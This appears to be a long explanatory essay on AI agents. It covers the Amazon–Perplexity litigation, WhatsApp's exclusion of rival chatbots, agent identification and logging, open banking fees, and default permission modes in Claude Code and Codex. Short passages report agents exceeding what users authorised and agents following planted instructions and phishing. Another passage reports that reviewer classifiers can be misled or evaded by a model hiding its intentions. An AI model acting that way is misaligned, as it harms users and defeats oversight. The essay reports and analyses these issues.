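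The answer may depend on whether the law treats the user or the agent's provider as the one who acts. In comments that accompany *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman discusses two earlier cases that point in different directions. In the Cablevision case, a company recorded television programmes for its customers, and the court treated the customers as the ones who made the copies because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with it, which made the requests harder to block. Goldman concludes that a software provider that does enough for its users will at some point become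 the legally relevant actor, and that nobody can yet see where that point is.

| | Programming interface | Browser on the user's computer | Browser on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets the agent in | The platform, by issuing a credential | The user, unless the platform detects the agent | The user, unless the platform detects the agent |
| Which computer contacts the platform | Usually the developer's | The user's | The developer's |
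| What the developer holds | A credential with limits that the platform set | In Comet's case, screenshots but no password | Access to a logged-in session |
| Position under the CFAA if the platform objects | Not at issue in Amazon's case | The developer probably did not access the platform, on the facts of Comet | Open, and closer to *Power Ventures* |

The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to keep the browser on the user's machine. That is probably good for privacy, since the password can stay there too. But two services that look identical to the customer may also have different legal positions, depending on where the developer runs the browser.

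### Security, control and the shop's own page

Amazon's case for a veto rested partly on security. Kaba cited researchers who had got Comet's assistant to leak data through planted instructions, and others who reported that it had followed an obvious phishing email to a fake website and asked the user for banking details. Kaba also complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods. EFF's statement that the password stays on the device describes what the software does, so it can be true even if the terms allow more. A customer might reasonably care about the terms as well as the software's behaviour.

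Amazon's evidence looked weaker on appeal. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks, which Perplexity said it had since addressed. Only one of the attacks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Prompt injection is a serious weakness in agents generally, but Amazon had presented little evidence of harm to its own store.

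Amazon also argued that Comet spoiled the shopping experience it had spent billions of dollars developing. It said the agent might miss the best price, for example, and did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Smith found this harm rather abstract, and thought it just as unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it sells advertising on pages that an agent may skip. The Decoder reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting that business.

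Amazon's better argument is that agents should disclose themselves to shops, just as food delivery apps and online travel agencies deal openly with the restaurants and airlines whose products they sell. Without disclosure, a shop has no way to slow down a faulty agent or ask its developer to fix it. But disclosure also makes an agent easy to refuse. The Ninth Circuit noted that a user-agent string identifying Perplexity's Assistant would let Amazon block it. Perplexity would therefore have been giving a rival, which launched its own agentic products in 2025, the means to shut it out.

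The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, told the court that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). It also thought the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The group's concern is fair, because calling the agent the user's tool also helps its developer in other disputes, such as one over an order the user never wanted. Smith tried to limit the problem by saying that the ruling did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

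Perplexity's supporters were concerned about people other than shoppers. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that journalists and researchers need automated tools to investigate platforms at scale, including for studies of online discrimination. If a platform could make using such a tool a federal offence by objecting to it, the platform could use the law to stop people examining its conduct. EFF similarly objected to giving companies "veto power" over how the public uses publicly available pages. After the ruling, Knight Institute lawyer Jake Karr called it a win for user control.

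These arguments are strong against criminal liability but weaker on whether a shop must serve an agent it can recognise, which the court did not have to decide. Vacating the injunction removed an order against Perplexity without requiring Amazon to take down its barriers.

### What Amazon can still do

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is still at an early stage. The panel ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the two anti-hacking laws, given the evidence so far. It left open claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

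Amazon soon turned to those terms in an amended complaint filed on September 21, which relies more on contract law than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that the data took a different path from the one described in the court's opinion, it will undermine the fact on which the ruling depended.

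The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to the store now saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, described the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

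Terms of use shift the pressure from the developer to the customer, who agreed to them, probably without reading them. Goldman worries that if more websites adopt such rules, people will accidentally run into legal trouble unless they check their permission to use each site. But he also understands why the law might respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's, since server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic. He expects no easy answer. For now, a Muse user who wants something from Amazon can buy it manually. Kitson doubts that the block will affect Amazon's sales much, since few people yet shop through agents.

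### WhatsApp closes a programming interface

While Meta wanted its own agent in Amazon's store, it was keeping other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Businesses message their customers there through a programming interface called the WhatsApp Business Platform. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main service on the platform was a general-purpose AI assistant. The change took effect on January 15, 2026 for companies already using the platform. An airline could still run a chatbot that answered questions about bookings, but OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app.

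Meta said that it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers and that general chatbots put a heavy load on it. AI companies could still reach people through app stores and their own websites, but some people had been using ChatGPT in WhatsApp because they were already there, and their wish to continue did not affect Meta's decision. The developers also could not work through the screens made for human users, as Comet did, because a service that answers huge numbers of people needs the business interface, and Meta controls who may use it.

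Users could not block the new terms themselves, but competition authorities intervened. Italy's authority had been investigating Meta's integration of its assistant into WhatsApp since July 2025. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it examined whether the company was abusing a dominant position. The European Commission opened an investigation that month covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, because waiting for a final decision might do rivals lasting damage. In March, Meta responded by offering to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee.

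These steps were provisional, like the injunction against Perplexity, and none of them decided whether Meta had broken the law. The legal question also differed from the one in Amazon's case. Under competition law, the platform's power and the effect of its refusal on rivals matter, while the path of the data hardly does. A small shop could probably refuse the same chatbots without attracting a regulator's attention. Meta's offer also shows that a platform can
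allow access for a fee, which, if high enough, may keep out many of the companies that a ban would.

### Signed requests and the list of admitted agents

Much of the fight over Comet concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that any program can fake, for example by copying Chrome's. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's protocols, would let websites check an agent's identity cryptographically. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The website then fetches the public key and checks the signature, which a program cannot forge without the private key.

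A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request. It does not show whether a user authorised the purchase or whether the agent has been reading planted instructions. An operator that wants its agent to pass for a human can leave the agent's requests unsigned. Operators therefore have no reason to sign unless websites treat signed agents better, and Perplexity would have gained little from a signature that helped Amazon refuse its agent.

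The method is simplest for agents that run on their operator's servers, because the private key can stay there. If Perplexity shipped one key inside every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity could instead sign requests on its servers before the user's browser sent them, but this would involve the company more closely in the traffic to Amazon, and its lawyers might advise against that after the August ruling. An agent that runs on its operator's servers is therefore the easiest to identify but has the weakest protection under the ruling.

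Someone must then decide which operators' signatures to accept. A company the size of Amazon can keep its own list of operators and change it whenever it likes. A small shop will more likely leave that decision to the firm that already filters its traffic. Cloudflare, which promoted Web Bot Auth early on and handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, keeps a list of bots and agents that it has verified. Its customers can make exceptions, but many will presumably accept its classification, so an operator missing from the list may have difficulty using the sites of thousands of shops that never made a decision about it. Anyone can use the standard, and a hobbyist can create a pair of keys in a minute, but they would still have to persuade Cloudflare, or each shop individually, to recognise them.

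## Who can see the data an agent reads and the record it leaves?

A website can use a signature to identify which operator sent a request, but the signature doesn't limit who reads the data that comes back. Suppose Maria, the café owner, asks her agent whether she has already paid the olive oil supplier's March invoice. The agent has to check her bank account, which it reaches through a connector, a service that another company runs to link agents with banks.

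### The path of one question

Maria types the question on her laptop, where the agent's app and the operating system can read it. The app encrypts the question and sends it to the developer's servers. Encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the question on the network from reading it, but the developer normally has to decrypt the text before a language model can process it. If the developer rents its model from another company, that company receives the text too, often with the earlier conversation.

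The model then produces a tool call containing the supplier's name and a range of dates. The connector receives those inputs but not the rest of the conversation, unless the model copies some of it into the call. The connector then requests the March transactions from the bank, which sees the account and dates requested but not Maria's question.

The bank's reply lists every payment Maria made that month, including her staff's wages and perhaps a bill from a clinic. The reply goes back through the connector to the developer's servers, where the model reads it. Maria sees only "Yes, on March 14", but two other companies have received the full list. If the bank had offered a scope limited to payments to one supplier, they would have received only the line showing that payment.

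### Where the model runs

The developer could instead put the model on Maria's laptop. A larger business might run the model on cloud machines that it rents and administers itself. The table compares these arrangements with the developer's cloud.

| | On the user's device | In the developer's cloud | In the customer's own cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the question and the answer | The user, and anyone who administers the device | The developer, and possibly the companies that supply its model and servers | The customer's administrators, and possibly the company that owns the machines |
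| Who decides how long to keep them | The user, as far as the app allows | The developer, within its contracts and the law | The customer |
| Whom a court would probably order to hand them over | The user | The developer | The customer, and sometimes the cloud company |
| What the connector and the bank see | The tool call and the transactions | The same | The same |

An app on the user's device may still send data elsewhere for processing. Perplexity's Comet ran in the user's browser but sent screenshots to the company's servers. Models small enough for a phone are less capable, so some products pass harder requests to a server. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute servers to handle such requests. They are designed to keep nothing after they reply, and Apple publishes their software so that outside researchers can check this.

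Running an agent in a business's own cloud protects the business's data from the agent's developer, but it may leave employees worse off. Their employer can now read what they ask the agent, and they may mind that more than a distant software company reading it.

Whoever stores the data also has to respond to legal demands for it. In May 2025 the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The order stayed in force until September. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from keeping their data. Ordinary users had no such agreement, and most had probably never heard of the case.

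### Why the record matters in a dispute

Suppose Maria later lets the agent pay invoices, and it pays the oil supplier twice. Her bank statement shows two payments, both with valid authorisation. The developer's log might show that she approved the second payment, that the agent tried again because the bank's first reply was lost, or that the agent followed instructions planted in an email.

If Maria complains to the bank, the bank can point to its own record of a valid token. If she complains to the developer, she has to ask a company that may be at fault to provide the evidence against itself. She could ask the agent what happened, but the model would generate that answer too, and the answer might be wrong.

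Being able to see the data and the record therefore gives a party some authority, even if it cannot stop a payment. The developer can notice the error first and decide how much to tell Maria and the bank. Maria may have a right to her money back but no way to prove it.

A legal right to see records helps only if somebody keeps them. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, gives consumers a right to electronic data about their financial products. But as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) noted in August 2025, the section does not require a bank to keep any information about a consumer.

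### Too little logging, or too much

Companies that use agents face a similar gap. In September 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, which analyzes what MCP leaves out. The protocol's latest release lets a company's IT staff use their existing identity provider to decide which agents can reach which systems, which Duraphe calls a real improvement. But MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, so a company may know exactly what it allowed an agent to do and still be unable to find out what the agent did.

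Tracing means giving a task one identifier and including it in every request the task causes. Without it, the developer may have an entry for Maria's question at 10:03, the connector may have one under a different number, and the bank may have one that lists only the connector. An investigator could probably match these entries by hand if all three companies cooperated, but this gets much harder when the connector handles thousands of agents in the same minute. Developers can build their own tracing, but the trace ends at the first company that doesn't support it.

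A complete record would resemble what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls decision–action lineage. This chain runs from the source data through the model's inference and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents.

Such a chain would combine Maria's questions, the emails the agent read and much of her financial information. An employer with a similar log could learn which employees had asked an assistant about an illness or a job elsewhere. These records would also attract thieves, and a court could demand them.

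A developer could log less, for example by recording that the agent read message 412 at 10:03 and which permission it used, without copying the message. That record would often be enough to show who authorised an action. It would not explain a double payment that began with an instruction hidden in the message, particularly if the instruction was on a linked page that the sender controls and has since changed.

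The developer might therefore keep the full text for a month and the outline for longer, or store the full text encrypted with a key that only Maria holds. Encryption would give her evidence for a dispute and keep the developer from browsing it, but it would also make it harder for the developer to notice that the same fault was affecting hundreds of other customers. No way of keeping records seems to give everyone what they want here, so it matters more who gets to choose.

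### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

Some of what an agent stores also makes it more useful. Many assistants keep a memory of the user's preferences and history, so Maria does not have to explain every week which supplier delivers on Tuesdays. If she moves to another assistant without that memory, she has to teach the new one from the beginning. This is a switching cost, something a user must spend or lose to change providers.

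Current products let users take some of the record with them. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations as a file. Since late 2025, Anthropic has let users bring memory into Claude by asking their old assistant to write out what it remembers and pasting the result into Claude. They can also copy Claude's memory out as text. Moving memory this way needs no shared standard because any language model can read a list of preferences in plain English.

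This method is still rough because the old assistant writes the list and may leave things out, and a user who has forgotten what the assistant knew will not notice. A file of old conversations is more complete, but it may not contain the conclusions the company's software drew from them. Similarly, EU data protection law gives people a right to take a copy of the data they provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company inferred from that data.

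None of Maria's permissions transfer to the new agent. She would have to connect it to her mail provider and her bank, and decide again which payments need her approval. For an agent that does more than answer questions, this is probably a bigger nuisance than repeating her preferences. The bank connection also depends on whether the bank will give the new agent's developer access, an issue US banks and technology companies have been fighting over for years.

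### Who may fetch a customer's bank records?

American Banker's *Consumers urge CFPB to protect data in open banking plan* reports that more than 100 million Americans share their bank data with payment apps and other services, a practice known as open banking. Many apps get the data from intermediaries called data aggregators. Plaid is one of the largest.

In screen scraping, an aggregator such as Plaid asks for a customer's bank password, logs in as the customer and copies what it finds. JPMorgan Chase (2018), the largest US bank, announced that Plaid would use the bank's secure programming interface, and said this would protect customers' data and give them control over it. Customers no longer had to give Plaid their passwords. The interface also let JPMorgan count Plaid's requests and, eventually, charge for them.

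Section 1033 seemed to give customers control over their bank data. According to R Street Institute's *What is open banking* (2025), it defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. In October 2024 the CFPB issued an implementing rule that required banks to give data to any third party the customer had properly authorised, and prohibited "any fees or charges" for it.

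The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* lists the data the rule covered, including the past 24 months of transactions and account terms. The rule applied to banks with at least $850 million in assets, and the largest would have had to comply in April 2026.

Forcht Bank, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, challenged the rule in court. On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves paused the deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the case continued. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Reeves found that section 1033 probably covers only consumers and agents with something like a fiduciary duty to put the customer's interests first, which would exclude commercial third parties.

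That reading matters for AI agents, even though the word "agent" in the 2010 law did not refer to them. If it prevails, a company offering a personal finance agent could have its user's full consent and still have no right under section 1033 to fetch the user's records. The company might gain that right by accepting a fiduciary duty, but few software companies would want to.

### JPMorgan sets a price

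Before the court acted, JPMorgan told financial technology companies in July 2025 that it would charge substantial fees for data it had previously supplied for free, as Banking Dive reported. Plaid agreed to pay in September, but neither company would disclose the price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025).

JPMorgan also signed new contracts with three other intermediaries, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. Together with Plaid, they account for more than 95% of the data requests that reach the bank, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*. The intermediaries reportedly negotiated the fees down. The fees vary by use case, and the total rises with the volume of data.

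An analyst quoted in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) expected JPMorgan's agreement with Plaid to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept paid access to data.

### Security, cost and control

The banks have a reasonable case on security. A customer who taps "agree" in an app may not know where the data will go. One customer told the CFPB that she had used such apps for easy transfers and had "no idea" that data brokers would get her information. Reeves also faulted the CFPB for failing to weigh the combined security risks of compulsory access, according to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*. The Bank Policy Institute argues that a customer's permission should not be enough by itself to give a company access. Other banking groups say that a "representative" must be more than an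 app where somebody clicked through a consent screen, according to *Nearly 14,000 voices weigh in* (2025), the law firm Goodwin's review of the comments.

The banks say the 2024 rule made them build and maintain expensive interfaces for other companies' benefit. JPMorgan counted 1.89 billion data requests in June 2025. Only a small fraction came from something a customer was doing at the time, according to PaymentsJournal's *Plaid agrees to pay JPMorgan Chase fees to access data*. The rest were presumably apps refreshing their data in the background.

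The intermediaries and their allies argue from the customer's interests. Todd Zywicki, a law professor who once led a CFPB task force, told The Center Square, a news service, that banks already collect and protect the data and must give it to customers for free. In Zywicki's view, the only question is whether someone else can collect it on the customer's behalf. A bank can use the same records to sell its own products, so customers who cannot easily share them will find it harder to discover a better savings account elsewhere. Zywicki also expects customers to end up paying any fee a bank charges an app. A Stripe executive called JPMorgan's fees "extortionate". Plaid said its deal would not affect its current customers' prices.

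The cost argument is hard to test because neither the fees nor JPMorgan's costs are public. Suncoast, a credit union, estimated that answering a customer's data request costs between 5 and 25 cents, according to PYMNTS's *14,000 Open Banking Rule Comments Show Deep Divides Over Privacy*. At 5 cents each, the requests JPMorgan received in June 2025 would have cost it about $95 million, or more than $1.1 billion a year at that rate. That looks far too high for automated replies from a bank of its size. Suncoast may have been counting a customer's whole visit to an app as one request, or a small institution may pay more per request. CNBC speculated that the contract might cost Plaid up to $300 million a year, but that estimate is not enough to tell whether JPMorgan is covering its costs or making a profit.

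JPMorgan charges different prices for different uses of the data, which is a little suspicious because sending a list of transactions should cost about the same whether it goes to a budgeting app or to a payment service that competes with the bank. Some uses may involve more fraud or heavier traffic, but a bank could also charge most where it has most to lose from competition.

The security argument supports checking who receives the data and requiring them to protect it, and the 2024 rule already imposed duties on third parties. Charging a fee does not make an app safer. It could encourage small companies to go back to using customers' passwords and screen scraping, which remains common. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would keep scraping available as an alternative to banks' interfaces. Customers would have a right to opt out of scraping, but banks could not block it for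 customers who had not opted out.

### The state of the rule

The CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025. It asked for comments on who counts as a representative, how to handle fees, and what risks the rule creates for security and privacy, according to its *Personal financial data rights*. It received 13,989 comments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. The text was not yet public. After the review, the CFPB still has to publish the proposal and take comments before it can issue a final rule.

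In June 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* reported that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones. That limit might suit a person who opens a budgeting app once a week. An agent that checks a balance every hour makes 720 requests in a 30-day month, so its developer could use up the free requests quickly and would then have to pass on the cost or make the agent check less often.

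Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the fee terms. The 2024 rule remains on the books, and the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule.

None of this would help Maria with her café's account, because the federal rule covers only consumer accounts. Two matching bills in the New York legislature would extend the right of access to small businesses and ban fees, although federal banking law might override the ban. Both bills were still in committee in June. For now, her agent's access to the account depends largely on a contract, which she has probably never seen, between her bank and the company that runs the connector.

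## How much do default settings decide?

Maria has no say in the contract between her bank and the connector, but she can change her agent's settings. Suppose the agent is set by default to pay any invoice under $200 without asking her. She could lower the limit in a minute, but if she never does, someone at the developer has decided which invoices the agent can pay without her approval.

### Why people keep the setting they start with

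Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means finding the right menu and working out what the options do. People may also read the default as a recommendation, so Maria might assume the developer knows that $200 is safe for a café. Finally, people tend to treat the default as something they already have and judge a change by what they would lose. A user whose agent already pays small bills sees approving them as a chore, while one whose agent has always asked sees automatic payment as a loss of control.

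The best-known evidence comes from pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large US company where employees originally had to sign up for the 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through an employer. In 1998 the company began enrolling new staff automatically unless they opted out, putting 3% of their pay into a money market fund, which is safe but grows slowly. According to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, participation fifteen months later was 48 percentage points higher among new staff and 11 points higher overall. The overall figure is smaller because the company did not automatically enrol existing employees.

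Many of the new members also kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. The default got more people to save, but it probably also left some with a lower savings rate or a more conservative fund than they would have chosen on their own.

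Defaults have a strong effect on pension enrolment. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. They found a medium-sized average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Where people had two options, making one the default raised its share by about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a clear increase, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced the share of people who chose it. Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

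The influence of a default also depends on how long people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This should worry designers of agent approval screens, because the screens tend to appear when the user is busy with something else.

### Paying to be the default

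Companies pay large sums for default placement. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, partly through contracts that made it the default on iPhones, Android phones and several browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for this placement in 2021, and about half of US searches went through the defaults those contracts covered. In 2020 Google projected that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple chose a different default. Mehta also noted that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That figure probably overstates the default's effect, because people who dislike Bing may have stopped using Edge.

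None of this shows whether people stay with Google out of inattention or because they like it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations through a field experiment with desktop users. When they required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that few people used Google only because they hadn't bothered to switch. They paid other users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep using it. They changed the default from Google to Bing for another group, and many never switched back, which does point to inattention.

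The results fit together if a default works partly by determining which products people get to know. Most users shown a choice screen pick Google, but they have rarely used anything else, and some would like Bing if they tried it. Asking people what they want therefore weakens a default less than one might hope.

Mehta's remedy, issued in September 2025, extends to AI assistants. Google may still pay for placement, but it may not make exclusive deals for its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. A phone maker can take Google's money for Gemini and install a rival assistant as well. In December, Mehta also limited Google's default agreements to one year. Both sides have appealed. The remedy gives phone makers a yearly chance to sell the default to another company, but it does not give the phone's owner any new choice. Users may also be less likely to switch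 from a default assistant than from a default search engine, because they would have to replace its memory and permissions.

### What coding agents do without asking

An agent's default permission mode has more immediate consequences, since it determines which actions the agent takes on its own and which need approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. The best data come from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. The two leading coding agents have different default permission modes.

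OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox, a closed-off area that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026, Codex could do most things inside the project folder without asking, but had no network access unless the user approved it.

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits and commands. Its newer auto mode sends risky-looking actions to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented this as a research preview that users had to switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, and in October Anthropic said it would also make it the default in most of its Claude apps,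 which many people use for work other than programming.

| | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, standard setting (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files in the project folder | Reading files and editing most files in the project folder | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, offline |
| Asks the user | Before most edits, commands and network requests | In a few cases, such as the first time the agent reads a file outside the folder | Before edits outside the folder or commands that need the network |
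| Reviews other actions | The user | The classifier | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user turns it on |
| Who can impose a setting on users | Administrators | Administrators; Anthropic can also switch the mode off remotely | Administrators |

In a company, the employee using an agent may not have the final say over its settings. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode in managed settings, which Anthropic says employees cannot override. They can also make auto mode the default for everyone, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees. OpenAI similarly gives requirements that a company sets centrally precedence over those stored on an employee's machine. Administrators can also restrict who or what may review Codex's requests.

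Anthropic gave individual subscribers a week's notice before changing the default to auto mode, and gave enterprise administrators extra time to review the change. Anyone who had already chosen a different mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Pressing two keys returns a session to Manual mode, so the effort of switching should be a weak reason to stay in auto mode. The implied recommendation is a much stronger reason, since the company that built the agent says auto mode is safer.

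### How users respond to approval requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August announcement. Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule lets nearly any action through without a prompt.

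Habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was above 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

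Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were checking for safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more steering whether or not it is dangerous.

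Many people therefore abandoned Manual mode even though it was the default, which seems inconsistent with the pension study. This is probably because people rarely notice a pension default, whereas Manual mode interrupts its users many times a day, and each interruption gives them a reason to change it. If so, users will tend to abandon strict defaults for agents and keep permissive ones, because nothing prompts them to reconsider a permissive setting until something goes wrong.

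### Does a click count as a decision?

Most requests are harmless, so users might approve nearly 97% of them even if they read every one, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in the standard mode. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which cannot get tired, approved 713 of the 720. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

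A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. For its August announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so a typical tester would have added very little as a second check.

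The testers knew their own files were not at risk, and a developer whose company database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change it wanted to make. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points could be considerably overstated and still be large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if frequent prompts tire people.

The same announcement reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections are just requests for changes. Still, people who approve nearly every command do make decisions when they are asked about what they want and can understand what Claude proposes. An engineer who can't tell whether a long shell command is safe can still easily see that a plan would replace the wrong part of the program.

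A single approval is therefore poor evidence that the user decided anything. The user chose the task and could have said no, but the designer chose which actions would trigger a question, how much the screen would explain and how many other questions would come before it. In the tester study, the designer's choices seem to have mattered more than the user's judgment. If Maria's agent pays the wrong supplier after she has tapped "approve" for the sixtieth time that day, and the payment is disputed, the log will show her consent but not the previous 59 taps.

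Auto mode makes the designer's role more obvious. Anthropic's default rules block actions such as deploying software to the public or deleting cloud storage in bulk, and the classifier then judges whether the user has authorised an exception. A user can add a limit in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to tell Claude not to upload the code. But Anthropic warns that this limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. A user who needs certainty has to write a formal rule, but most people will probably just type the instruction.

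### Fewer questions, better placed

The tester study is the strongest argument for asking users for approval less often. If people catch one dangerous command in six when they are fresh and one in twenty after 50 prompts, each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. Frequent prompts also push people towards settings with no checks. In Anthropic's analysis of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Those users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not all be due to the mode. On this evidence, Anthropic seems right to advise policymakers that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

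Automatic reviewers, however, make mistakes that a careful person would not. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Usually it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Someone who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged that for anyone who reviews each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Such users may be rare, but they can lose protection when a default designed for the average user replaces their own judgment.

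A mistake in a shared reviewer can also affect many more people than a tired user's approval of one bad command, because an attacker who learns how to get past the reviewer can use the same method against everyone who relies on it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They also caution that the reviewer may not catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since the request could look innocent.

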